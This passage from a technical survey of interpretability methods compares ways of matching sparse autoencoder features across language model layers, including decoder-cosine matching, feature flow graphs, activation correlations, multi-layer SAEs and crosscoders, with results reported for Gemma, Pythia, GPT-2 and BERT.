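The model then continued from this vector as if it had come from layer *t* + 1. From layer 10 onwards, its predictions got only slightly worse. They worsened least on web text, and on code they worsened more at the last layer.

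This is not strong evidence for the matches, because a simpler procedure did at least as well. The researchers reconstructed the vector with layer *t*'s own SAE and passed it on without any matching. In later layers, folded matching at best equalled this baseline, and in early layers it did worse. Between layers 20 and 21, where they varied the sparsity of the SAEs, matching increased the model's prediction error more than the baseline did. A single layer changes the residual stream so little that skipping one does limited harm, whether or not the features are matched correctly.

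### Why matching fails in the early layers

Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor early matches mainly to uneven L0, the number of features active on a typical token. The SAEs they used at layers 0 to 5 had L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68. Because L0 drops from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, many features can't have a partner that is active equally often.

To test this, they chose another set of SAEs whose L0 values were as similar as possible from layer to layer. With these SAEs, the reordered activations explained considerably more of the variance at the next layer. But they didn't repeat the label comparison on the new set, so it is unclear whether the matched features also became more similar in meaning.

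L0 doesn't seem to be the whole explanation for the poor early matches. In the SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues list, L0 stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, yet almost no pairs counted as the same until layer 10. They also suggest that early features may respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to label. Or the model may really change its representation more quickly in the early layers.

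A separate test compared five SAEs with different L0 values at layers 20 and 21. The variance explained by the matched features peaked at an L0 of about 70. With fewer active features, the SAEs captured too little of the vector, and with more than 100, matching them all correctly became harder. For a trace, it therefore makes sense to use SAEs with a similar L0 at every layer, even if Neuronpedia's default set has more labels.

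### Feature flow and the four origins of a feature

A layer's attention and MLP outputs change features and create new ones, but one-to-one pairing assumes that each feature continues one from the layer before. Laptev and colleagues therefore look for a feature's origin in both outputs as well as in the previous residual stream.

Their rule is simple. For a feature with decoder direction *f*, they take the feature *j* in another SAE whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with it:

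$$j = \arg\max_k \left( f \cdot d_k \right)$$

More generally, one can keep the *k* closest directions instead of one. This gives a table of links between two dictionaries,

$$T^{(A \to B)} = \mathbb{1}_{x>0}\left(\operatorname{top}_k\left(W_{\text{dec}}^{(A)\top}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{(B)}\right)\right)$$

where $\operatorname{top}_k$ sets all but the *k* highest cosines for each feature to zero, and the indicator turns the remaining positive ones into ones. Laptev and colleagues mostly use *k* = 1 and match backwards, from a feature to its predecessors, because their main question is where a feature came from.

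For a residual stream feature at layer *L*, let $s^{(R)}$ be its highest cosine with any feature of the previous residual stream, and let $s^{(M)}$ and $s^{(A)}$ be the same for the MLP and attention outputs of layer *L*. There are four cases:

| Case | $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ and $s^{(A)}$ | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | High | Both low | The feature existed already and the layer passed it on |
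| Processed | High | At least one high | The feature existed and a block changed or strengthened it |
| New | Low | At least one high | A block created the feature |
| Unexplained | Low | Both low | No single direction accounts for the feature |

What counts as a high similarity depends on the layer. Repeating the matching from layer to layer produces a flow graph, a chain of matched features with side branches for the MLP and attention features that contributed to them.

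Cosines alone can't confirm where a feature came from, so Laptev and colleagues checked them against activations. They took five random tokens from each of 250 samples of web text, 250 of children's stories, 250 of mathematical text and 250 of Python code. For every active residual stream feature, they checked which of its three matched predecessors were also active on the same token, then grouped the features by the eight possible combinations, including none. Cosine scores differed visibly between the groups. Features whose only active predecessor was in the MLP output tended to have a high $s^{(M)}$ and a low $s^{(R)}$, as one would expect of new features.

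In Gemma 2 2B, the shares of features in the "nowhere" and "previous residual stream" groups were unstable until about layer 5. The mix of groups then changed little from layer 6 to layer 15. From layer 16 to layer 25, a growing share of features came only from the previous residual stream. The share coming only from the MLP rose briefly at layer 18 and then declined, which suggests that the last layers create fewer new features. Chains should therefore be most reliable late in the model, which agrees with Balagansky and colleagues' results.

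Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, with stages at layers 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31. Attention was a much more common origin there than in Gemma, and Laptev and colleagues suspect that the attention SAEs they had trained for Gemma were not good enough. Another limitation is that "nowhere" was the largest group overall in Gemma. A feature's assigned origin also varies by token. A feature that came only from attention on one token had a 45% chance of coming from both attention and the previous residual stream on another, so reporting its most common origin over many tokens is safer than relying on a single one.

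### Removing a predecessor

If a match reflects a real dependence, removing the predecessor should weaken or switch off the feature that follows. Laptev and colleagues tested this at layers 6, 12 and 18 with 35 web texts, five tokens from each, and up to 25 active features per token and layer. That came to 13,106 features. To remove a predecessor with decoder direction *d* and activation *a*, they changed the vector *h* at that place to

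$$h \leftarrow h + (r - 1)\,a\,d$$

with *r* = 0. Values of *r* between 0 and 1 weaken the predecessor and values above 1 strengthen it. They counted how often the target feature switched off, and also measured the relative drop in its activation, $1 - z_{\text{new}}/z_{\text{old}}$.

Removing the closest predecessor switched off the target much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. Removing all five worked no better than removing only the closest when the predecessors were in the MLP or attention output, but it did work better when a residual stream predecessor acted together with one of those blocks. Removing a single predecessor had more effect when it was the only active one. When several were active, switching off the target usually required removing them all. The target often stayed active even after all its matched predecessors were removed, so cosine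 matching had missed part of its origin.

The test is also not fully independent of the geometry. Suppose the predecessor is in the MLP output. Removing it subtracts $a\,d$ from the residual stream, which lowers the target's raw score by $a\,(w \cdot d)$, where *w* is the target's encoder row. If *d* has a high cosine with the target's decoder direction, and the target's encoder and decoder point in similar directions, the score has to fall. The result shows that the matched direction is present in the vector and large enough to matter, but not that the two features mean the same thing.

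### Steering with matched features

Laptev and colleagues also tried to change what the model writes about by intervening on matched features at several layers. To suppress a theme they called "Scientific concepts and entities", they started with ten features, including number 1,336 at layer 18, whose label mentions dark matter. They built flow graphs from these and kept the matched features with relevant labels. The model then continued the sentence "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is", and GPT-4o mini rated how strongly the theme appeared and how coherent the text was.

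Intervening on the matched features at all layers up to a given one worked better than intervening at a single layer, and both did better than using only the ten original features. The results also depended less on *r*. A plausible reason is that many small changes disturb the model's vectors less than one large change. However, this comparison used only one prompt and one theme, and the multi-layer method changed more features.

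Adding a theme was harder. For each of four themes (anger, mental health, weddings and religion), the researchers started from one feature at layer 12 and followed its matches through earlier and later layers until $s^{(R)}$ fell below 0.5. Steering across several layers generally made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent. For another theme, research methodology, the best single layer to steer was 5, although all the starting features were at layer 12 or later. The researchers had not tuned the steering strengths for this experiment, so the result is only suggestive.

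Feature 14,455 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has a label that mentions London. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy had already found that strong steering with this feature made the model write about fashion shows and art exhibitions. Its flow graph has fashion-related labels throughout the first half, and Laptev and colleagues conclude that the London feature retains some of the meaning of its predecessors. A wrong match in an early layer could also produce such a graph by chance, but this one fits the steering effect that Chalnev and colleagues had observed.

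### One partner each, or shared partners

One-to-one matching and highest-cosine matching fail in different ways. Chanin and colleagues' layer 0 SAE has separate features for lowercase *l* and capital *L*. Suppose the next layer's SAE has a single feature for both. One-to-one matching can pair only one of the two with the combined feature, and must pair the other with a feature that means something else. Matching forwards by highest cosine links both to the combined feature, but matching backwards from it finds only one of them unless *k* is at least 2. If the next layer splits a feature instead of merging two, backward matching finds both parts and forward matching finds only one. Matching in both directions is therefore worthwhile for a concept that may split and merge.

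One-to-one matching also makes each feature's match depend on the other features' matches. In the example with prices, feature 1 lost its closest match because feature 2 had no good alternative. Highest-cosine matching avoids this, but it can make a feature with a very common direction the predecessor of dozens of others. Both methods need a cutoff.

Matching by highest cosine seems to be slightly better in practice. Between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues found that carrying activations across with cosine links explained more variance than doing so with a one-to-one pairing. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* compares the two methods on 100 randomly chosen features per setting. A language model wrote a caption for each feature and judged whether the matched ones were similar. These are the percentages that it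 judged similar:

| Model and layers | SAE Match, direct | Feature flow, direct | SAE Match, chained | Feature flow, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 55.6 | 66.2 | – | – |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 17.2 | 20.4 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

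With 100 features per setting, differences of a few points mean little. The large effects are the drop with distance between layers and the poor results for Gemma. The Gemma SAEs were on MLP outputs, and there is no reason to expect consecutive MLP blocks to write the same thing in the same direction. A method that also used activations found a similar match for 58.6% of features at layers 12 and 13, so similar features did exist there. The GPT-2 SAEs were on the residual stream, the setting both weight-based methods were designed for.

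Chains did worse than direct matching in GPT-2, even though they are used to avoid long jumps between layers. But this test measures only whether the two ends of a chain have similar meanings. If a concept's meaning changes gradually, a correct chain would end at a feature with a different meaning, so a low score doesn't show that the links were wrong.

As a compromise, a feature can divide its weight among several partners. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for two SAEs on the same layer. Each feature's weight is its share of the total squared activation. An optimal transport plan then distributes the weights of one dictionary over the features of the other at the lowest total cost, with each feature sending or receiving exactly its own weight. In the paper's idealised model of splitting, a feature that divides into two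 parts with 70% and 30% of its squared activation has links of 0.7 and 0.3 to them. The cost can be based on decoder cosines, but computing the weights requires text. In a full dictionary, the plan must also match all the other features, which can change these links.

### Comparing what one feature writes with what another reads

Decoder cosines show whether two features add similar directions to the reconstruction. A different comparison asks how strongly a feature at layer B responds to what a feature at layer A represents. The raw score of feature *j* at layer B is $w_j \cdot x + b_j$. If feature *i* at layer A has activation $f_i$ and the residual stream carries its contribution unchanged to layer B, it adds $f_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i)$ to this score. The product of the later encoder and the earlier decoder contains these effects for all pairs:

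$$V = W_{\text{enc}}^{(B)}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{(A)}$$

Laptev and colleagues take this product from work on transcoders by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, who used it to find connections between features at different MLP blocks. Unlike a match by direction, the product has a natural sign and order. A negative entry means the earlier feature makes the later one less likely to be active.

With folded weights, which account for the thresholds, the entry becomes $\theta_i^A\,(w_j \cdot d_i)/\theta_j^B$, the fraction of feature *j*'s threshold that feature *i* supplies when it is just strong enough to be active. If $\theta_i^A = 10$, $\theta_j^B = 15$ and the dot product is 0.9, the fraction is 0.6, so feature *j* reaches its threshold only if other features contribute or feature *i* is more strongly active.

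A high product indicates that one feature influences another, but the two may represent different concepts. For example, a feature for Paris may strongly activate a feature for French cities at the next layer. Laptev and colleagues compared several choices of weights and of *k* for carrying activations between layers 14 and 15, and the decoder cosine with *k* = 1 explained the most variance. The product is more useful for finding which features contribute to a later one than for deciding which feature continues it.

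### What a cosine cutoff misses

Some features have no close match because several earlier ones combine to produce them. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. They looked at triples of a residual stream feature after layer 7, a feature of layer 8's MLP output, and a residual stream feature after layer 8. For triples whose features occurred together often enough, they removed the MLP feature's contribution and measured how much the last feature changed. They counted an effect as strong if the last feature's activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

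Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, neither the earlier residual stream feature nor the MLP feature had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. Even with a cutoff of 0.4, 62.1% had no match. But strong effects were more common when the MLP feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the target, occurring in 70.2% of those triples compared with 14.5% overall.

The figures were less extreme in Gemma 3 4B between layers 21 and 22, where 53.6% of the strong triples had no cosine as high as 0.7 and 18.9% had none as high as 0.4. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples in this model, so they can't tell how many strong effects a cosine search would miss overall.

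Most of the strong effects in this experiment are influences of one feature on another with a different direction, while a trace looks for the feature that continues the same concept. The 88% figure therefore doesn't mean that a cosine cutoff misses 88% of the links in a trace. The result does call for caution about new and processed features, because several other features may still have produced a concept's feature that has no close match at the previous layer.

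Droste and colleagues compared the effects only with decoder cosines, so their experiment also leaves open how well other weight comparisons would do. Removing an MLP feature's contribution and encoding the result again changes the target's raw score by exactly the MLP feature's activation times the decoder–encoder product. That product should therefore predict the effects much better than the decoder cosine does, apart from complications caused by TopK.

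SAE weights alone can't reveal influences that pass through the MLP block, because these depend on the block's own weights and nonlinear functions, which the SAEs don't contain. In a smaller test, Droste and colleagues removed the residual stream feature and measured the effect on the MLP feature. The effect was strong for 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs.

Matching a feature to the sum of several predecessors can mislead. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes two features at layer 3 of an image model with cosines of 0.44 and 0.48 to a feature at layer 4. Their combined direction has a cosine of 0.62, and the paper suggests that they jointly build the later feature. But another single feature at layer 3 has a cosine of 0.68, so geometry alone gives little reason to prefer the pair. Elsewhere in that model, cosines were a good guide, and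 in all but three of the steps between layers, the strongest connections in the model's computation led to the features with the highest cosine.

Two features can have a cosine of 1 and still respond to different inputs, as Li's copied features did. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that this can happen even between SAEs that reconstruct their input exactly, and that features with different directions can also activate in the same pattern. For example, if two perpendicular directions always occur together in fixed proportions, the features for those directions have a cosine of 0 but identical patterns of activation.

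## Matching features by when they activate

The alternative to comparing weights is to run text through the model and pair features that are active on the same tokens. This works even if a concept's direction changes a lot between two layers, because it compares the features' activations instead of their vectors. For the same reason, it can compare SAEs whose vectors are in different spaces, such as Gemma Scope's attention and residual stream SAEs.

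### Four measures

Let $a_t$ be the activation of a feature at the earlier layer on token *t*, and $b_t$ that of a feature at the later layer. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(b_t - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t - \bar{b})^2}}$$

It is 1 if one list is a scaled-up copy of the other, so the growth of activations with depth doesn't affect it.

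The other three measures ignore strength and only count tokens. If the earlier feature is active on $n_a$ tokens, the later one on $n_b$, and both on $n_{ab}$, then

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ab}}{n_a + n_b - n_{ab}}, \qquad P(\text{later} \mid \text{earlier}) = \frac{n_{ab}}{n_a}, \qquad P(\text{earlier} \mid \text{later}) = \frac{n_{ab}}{n_b}$$

The Jaccard overlap is the share of tokens with either feature that have both. The two conditional probabilities ask how often one feature is active given that the other is. Here are four invented pairs of features on a sample of one million tokens:

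| Pair | Earlier active | Later active | Both | P(later given earlier) | P(earlier given later) | Jaccard | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Became narrower | 1,000 | 200 | 190 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Became broader | 200 | 1,000 | 190 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Loosely related | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

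The Pearson values are for activations that are either 0 or 1. Jaccard and Pearson are the same whether a feature became narrower or broader, and only the conditional probabilities differ. Two unrelated features this rare would both activate on about one token in a million, so even the loosely related pair overlaps 100 times as often as chance would predict.

When a later feature is narrower than an earlier one, the model may have refined the concept, or the later SAE may have split it more finely or absorbed part of it into other features. If several later features together activate on nearly all of the earlier feature's tokens, splitting is the more likely explanation.

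### From layer to layer in GPT-2 small

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) applied all four measures to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They used residual stream SAEs with 24,576 features per layer and 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They compared every feature with every feature at the next layer, more than six billion pairs. Storing the activations would have required about three trillion numbers, so they updated running totals after each batch of text.

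For the three counting measures, they treated a feature as active only when its activation was at least 20% of its maximum. This makes features with different scales comparable, but one extreme activation can raise a feature's cutoff so far that its ordinary activations no longer count.

A feature counted as "passed through" if its activations had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 with those of a feature at the next layer. For example, a feature for panic passed through from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at each step. Its label changed from "terms related to panic and anxiety" to "words related to a sense of urgency or crisis" and back to "panic", although its activations hardly changed.

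More than half of the features had no such counterpart in the neighbouring layer, and the share rose to about 80% in the later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, matches by weights improved with depth. The models and SAEs differ, but the matching method may also contribute to the difference. Early features often respond to a single word, which makes near-perfect correlation between layers easy, while later ones depend on context and can respond to it slightly differently at each layer.

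Balcells and colleagues checked whether the next SAE had missed the features that disappeared by searching the part of the residual stream that this SAE failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of the missing features' directions there, and suggested that the features had split or merged. Drift in the features' directions could also produce this result, because they searched only along the old directions.

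### AND, OR and narrower features

Some features appear to combine features from the layer before. To find AND combinations, the researchers looked for a later feature that was almost never active unless two earlier features were also active (P(earlier given later) of at least 0.999 for each). One such feature, number 20,513 at layer 2, responds to mentions of Estonia. One of its predecessors has a label about the Baltic region, and the other has a label about place names, especially in Estonia. To find OR combinations, they looked for a later feature that was almost always active when either of two earlier features was. For example, a layer 1 feature for the word "Life" has one predecessor for organisations with "Life" in their names and another for terms like "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

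These tests check each relationship in only one direction. The later feature in an AND is active only where both predecessors are, but both predecessors could also be active on thousands of tokens where the later feature isn't. The later feature in an OR may often be active without either predecessor. A stricter test would count those tokens too.

Droste and colleagues used a score that comes closer to testing for an AND. For a residual stream feature *s*, an MLP feature *u* and a target *t*, it is

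$$\frac{E[t \mid s,u] - E[t \mid s] - E[t \mid u] + E[t]}{\text{sd}(t)}$$

where each *E* is the target's average activation on the tokens where the listed features are active. Suppose the target averages 0 overall, 1 when *s* is active and 1 when *u* is active. If it averages 2 when both are active, their effects simply add up and the score is 0. If it averages 6, the numerator is 4, which suggests that the combination matters.

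Balcells and colleagues also found features that seem to specialise. Feature 24,349 at layer 2 responds to the word "evidence" in legal, economic and scientific text, while the related feature 8,314 at layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court.

To find larger families, they linked features into a network by their similarity scores and ran algorithms that look for communities, which are groups with unusually many links among themselves. Many communities were simple chains with one feature per layer. Others, such as one for the programming language C++, contained several similar features at each layer. A community isn't necessarily a single concept. For example, one combined the names "Allen" and "Adams". A crosscoder does similar grouping during training.

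### How high a correlation is enough

Studies that match features by activation use very different cutoffs. Balcells and colleagues chose 0.95 by using automatic labels to judge whether random pairs of features meant the same thing, then raising or lowering the cutoff accordingly. Wrong labels probably pushed it too high. For example, a layer 0 feature labelled as a geographical location responds to the letters "ria". Its correlation with the "ria" feature at layer 1 is 0.992, but someone judging the pair by its labels would reject the match.

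Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, compared SAEs trained at seven points during the training of two small Pythia models. They matched features between consecutive points using the Hungarian algorithm, with correlation as the similarity, and discarded any pair with a correlation below 0.5.

Suvorikova and colleagues show that if a feature splits into parts that are active on separate tokens but otherwise copy its activations, the cosine similarity between the feature's activations and one part's is the square root of that part's share of the total squared activation. For features that are rarely active, this is almost the same as the Pearson correlation. An even split into two gives 0.71 for each half. A part therefore passes a cutoff of 0.95 only if it has at least 90% of the squared activation, while it passes a cutoff of 0.5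 with at least 25%. The strict cutoff suits checking whether a feature passed through unchanged, and the loose one suits a trace that has to follow splits.

The pairing method matters too. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) describes a simpler one-to-one method that repeatedly takes the most correlated pair still available. This keeps the best matches, but the total correlation can be lower than with the Hungarian algorithm. The paper also describes a many-to-one method that matches each feature to its most correlated partner, even if another feature already has that partner.

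Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, used many-to-one matching between different models and then removed the pairs that shared a partner, which usually improved their results slightly. A trace should keep these pairs, because features that share a partner may have merged. Their other filter is more useful. Many of the most correlated pairs responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and dropping them greatly increased the similarity score for the matched decoder directions. For two SAEs trained from different seeds on a one-layer model, the score rose from 0.73 to 0.94. Dropping the pairs for seven randomly chosen tokens instead left it unchanged.

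Any cutoff also needs a baseline for chance. Lan and colleagues compared their matches with random pairings, but a single match is the best of thousands of candidates, so it can easily beat a random pairing by chance. A better baseline comes from shifting one layer's activations by a few hundred tokens, so that the two lists no longer line up, and repeating the whole search. If the best partners in the shifted data reach 0.3, a match at 0.35 in the real data is weak evidence that the two features correspond.

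Stecher and colleagues used a similar approach to link broad features at one layer with narrower ones at later layers. They set the required overlap so that they expected at most ten links by chance, and kept only links that appeared in at least 80% of random resamples of the text. They also required the two features to occur together more often than chance, but their formula for this is too lenient because it divides the overlap by both features' frequencies instead of one. Even two unrelated features pass unless the narrower one is active on at least half of all tokens.

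### Rare features and the choice of text

A feature that is active on one token in a million has about ten activations in a sample of 10 million, so a single chance overlap with another feature can change their correlation considerably. Balcells and colleagues treated pairs with ten or fewer joint activations as never occurring together. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs fell into this group with 2 million tokens, and 86% with 10 million. Using 100 million tokens barely changed the correlations on average, but an average over billions of pairs is little evidence about one rare feature. Stecher and colleagues used only 20,000 tokens and considered only features active on at least 0.5% of them, or 100 tokens. This threshold makes the correlations more reliable but excludes most narrow features.

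The kind of text also matters. In a sample of only French news, a feature for French and a feature for news are active on the same tokens and look like a match. Adding English news and French fiction separates them. Lan and colleagues got broadly similar overall scores from two web text collections and from samples of different sizes. Suvorikova and colleagues found that SAEs trained from different seeds on a very small model agreed slightly less on stories about families than on stories about animals. The gap was only 2.6% and did not appear consistently in larger models. Both studies averaged over whole dictionaries, so their results don't rule out a large effect on a particular concept.

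The text used to train an SAE can matter more than the text used to match its features. In TopK SAEs with 12,288 features on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, about 55% of features are shared between SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds. A feature counts as shared if its closest decoder direction in the other SAE passes a fixed cosine cutoff. With different training text, only 6% to 29% are shared, and the overlap is lowest when one SAE is trained on simple children's stories and the other on a broad collection of text. Changing the activation function or the sparsity has less effect, with 33% to 60% of features shared. All these figures overstate the overlap, because several features can match the same partner.

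Lan and colleagues saw similar effects when they compared two sets of SAEs trained on different text for Pythia-70M. The sets resembled each other at layers 1, 3 and 5 but had almost nothing in common at layers 2 and 4. One set was also trained on about 80 times as much text, so the choice of text may not be the only cause. A trace should use SAEs trained on the same data at every layer, because otherwise a missing match may reflect a difference in training data.

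### Choosing between weights and activations

Matching by weights, as SAE Match and feature flow do, takes one matrix multiplication and treats rare and common features alike. Matching by activations takes millions of tokens and misses features that the sample rarely activates. When the features come from different layers, it can also miss matches because attention moves information between tokens. If an attention block copies information from "Paris" to the next token, the earlier feature may be active on "Paris" and the later one on the next token, with a correlation of zero.

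*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* matches features without needing identical tokens. It takes the tokens that activate each feature most, represents them by the model's vectors at a single layer, and measures the distance between the two features' sets of vectors. The same language model judged this method's matches and feature flow's. Between GPT-2's layers 5 and 6, it rated 68.2% of this method's matches similar, barely more than feature flow's 66.2%. The gap was much larger for Gemma 2 2B's MLP outputs between layers 12 and 25, at 33.6% against 10.0%. The comparison somewhat favours matching by activations, because the judge read captions written from the features' most activating tokens.

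A feature's decoder direction may also change while its activations stay similar. Stecher and colleagues followed about 50 long-lived features in each Pythia model. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, these features' activations already correlated strongly with their final activations, but their decoder directions were about as similar to their final directions as random directions would be. The method accounts for part of this contrast because it selected features whose activations matched from one point in training to the next.

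For a trace, the two methods work best together. Decoder cosines can provide a shortlist of perhaps 20 candidates at the next layer. Activations on the contrast set and on several million tokens of varied text can then rank them. It is also worth searching the whole next dictionary by correlation once, since a concept that has drifted may not be on the shortlist. When the two methods disagree, the way they disagree suggests what to check:

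| Decoder directions | Activations | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The feature carried over |
| Similar | Different | One SAE split or absorbed the concept, attention moved it to other tokens, or the later feature is rarely active |
| Different | Similar | The direction drifted, or two different concepts occur together in the sample |
| Different | Different | The concept is new, has disappeared, or is missing from one dictionary |

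*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that a feature in a TopK SAE can have the right direction and still almost never activate, because other features may nearly always score higher. Two SAEs that start from the same weights could also have similar directions for features that respond to different things. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that the decoder directions of an SAE on Pythia-160M changed so little in training that the final directions still had an average matched cosine of 0.895 with the random starting ones. Shared starting weights are a possible concern for Gemma Scope, but they can't explain most matches there, because its shared seed didn't preserve the feature numbering.

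The hardest case is when two features in different layers have similar activations but different directions. They may represent the same concept, whose direction drifted between layers, or two concepts that often occur in the same texts. If the direction drifted, the features may still match by cosine similarity from one layer to the next. If the concepts are different, new texts that contain only one of them can show it. For example, French sentences without accents would activate a feature for French at layer 10 but not a feature for accented letters at layer 14.

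## One dictionary for all layers: multi-layer autoencoders and crosscoders

When each layer has its own dictionary, researchers have to match features across layers after training. Training one dictionary on several layers at once avoids this because each feature keeps the same index at every layer. A researcher can find a concept's features once and follow those indices through the model. The difficulty is then in designing the dictionary, because the design must define in advance what makes a feature at layer 3 the same as one at layer 10.

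### A single dictionary for BERT

As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) was the first work to track features across layers without labels. Yun, Chen and colleagues pooled the vectors from all layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, and learned one dictionary that could rebuild any of them as a sparse sum of directions. An iterative algorithm, rather than an encoder, computes the activations for each vector separately.

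To see where in the model a feature matters, they averaged its 1,000 largest activations at each layer and plotted this importance score against depth. The curves were fairly smooth, with features that were strong in early layers fading gradually and features that peaked late building up over several layers.

Feature 30 responds to the word "left". At layer 0 it was equally active whether "left" was a verb, as in "he left the house", or something else, as in "the left hand". By layer 2 it was more active on the verb, and by layer 4 its activation separated the two uses almost perfectly. A classifier that used only this activation detected the verb with an F1 of 96.5%, slightly better than the 96.3% of a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

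A feature's meaning can still change between layers even though its index stays the same. Another feature responds at layer 8 to unit conversions, such as a length in inches followed by centimetres in brackets. At layers 4 and 6, it responds to other text with brackets, including sports results and film casts. Its importance score at layer 4 therefore measures something much broader than unit conversion. Someone tracing a concept with a shared dictionary still has to run the contrast set at every layer.

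### The multi-layer SAE

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. A multi-layer SAE has the architecture of an ordinary one, but it trains on residual stream vectors from every layer, so each token in a 12-layer model supplies 12 separate examples. The SAE receives no information about which layer a vector came from.

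Most of these SAEs had 64 times as many features as the vectors have dimensions, and used TopK to keep 32 features active per vector. Vectors from later layers have larger norms and would dominate a squared error, so the researchers standardised the vectors and measured the error as a share of their variance. Training took about as much compute as training a separate SAE of the same size for every layer.

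On three small Pythia models, the multi-layer SAE reconstructed each layer's vectors about as well as an SAE trained on that layer alone. It did less well on larger and newer models, leaving 21% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with about 8% to 11% in the Pythia models and GPT-2 small.

The residual stream is a running sum, so Lawson and colleagues expected features to switch on at some layer and stay active. To test this, they turned each feature's activations on a token into a distribution over layers:

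$$P(L = \ell) = \frac{h(x_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} h(x_{\ell'})}$$

Here $h(x_\ell)$ is the feature's activation on the token's vector at layer $\ell$. The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer, and grows as the activity spreads across layers. One can compute it for a single token or for many tokens together. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength. Its variance is 0 on each token but 9 over both.

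Real features behaved much like this one. Across 10 million tokens, the average variance of a single feature was between 54% and 88% of the variance of all features together, depending on the model. But a feature's variance on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of its variance across all tokens. Most features were active at many layers across the sample, but usually at just one layer on any one token.

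Larger models had higher shares over many tokens, which fits the finding that vectors of neighbouring layers are more similar in larger models. However, a simpler measure, the number of layers at which a feature is active on at least 10,000 tokens, did not increase with model size.

Features may have lasted so briefly on single tokens because the concept's direction drifted, so that a different feature fitted it better at the next layer. TopK may also have dropped a feature because 32 others had larger activations there. Lawson and colleagues checked whether the dictionary contained near-copies of the same feature for different layers, and found few pairs with high cosine similarity. This check could not detect features that represent one concept at different layers but point in very different directions.

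### Translating the layers first

If drift is the problem, translating every layer's vectors into a common space should help. Lawson and colleagues did this with the tuned lens, a method by Belrose and colleagues that learns a linear map and an offset for each layer to convert its vectors into the last layer's space. The method learns these by predicting the model's output from the converted vectors. Lawson and colleagues then trained the multi-layer SAE on the converted vectors.

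The researchers expected the opposite result. Over many tokens, a feature's share of the total variance fell to between 37% and 41%. On single tokens, the activity became more spread out, but the heatmaps of activity by layer showed only a modest change. This may be partly because the tuned lens is trained to make vectors useful for predicting the next token, which does not necessarily align the directions that two layers use for French.

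Lawson and colleagues also tried joining the vectors from all layers into one long vector and encoding that, but they abandoned this design. It gives each token one set of activations for the whole model, so a researcher can't plot a feature's activation by layer. They also doubted that one set of features could describe a token at every depth, because an early layer mostly represents the word itself while a later one represents its context. Anthropic's crosscoders do use one set of activations across layers.

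### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder has separate encoder and decoder weights for every layer, but a single list of activations. Let $x^l$ be a token's vector at layer *l*. Then

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^l\,x^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^l = W_{\text{dec}}^l\,f + b_{\text{dec}}^l$$

The encoder adds up evidence for each feature from all layers. The decoder then rebuilds each layer's vector from the same activations, using that layer's own directions. Feature 7 has one activation per token and, in an 18-layer model, 18 decoder directions. Training minimises

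$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \lVert x^l - \hat{x}^l \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^l \rVert$$

where $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^l \rVert$, the decoder norm, is the length of feature *i*'s direction at layer *l*. The penalty has to include these norms. Otherwise, training could halve every activation and double every decoder direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged but halve the penalty.

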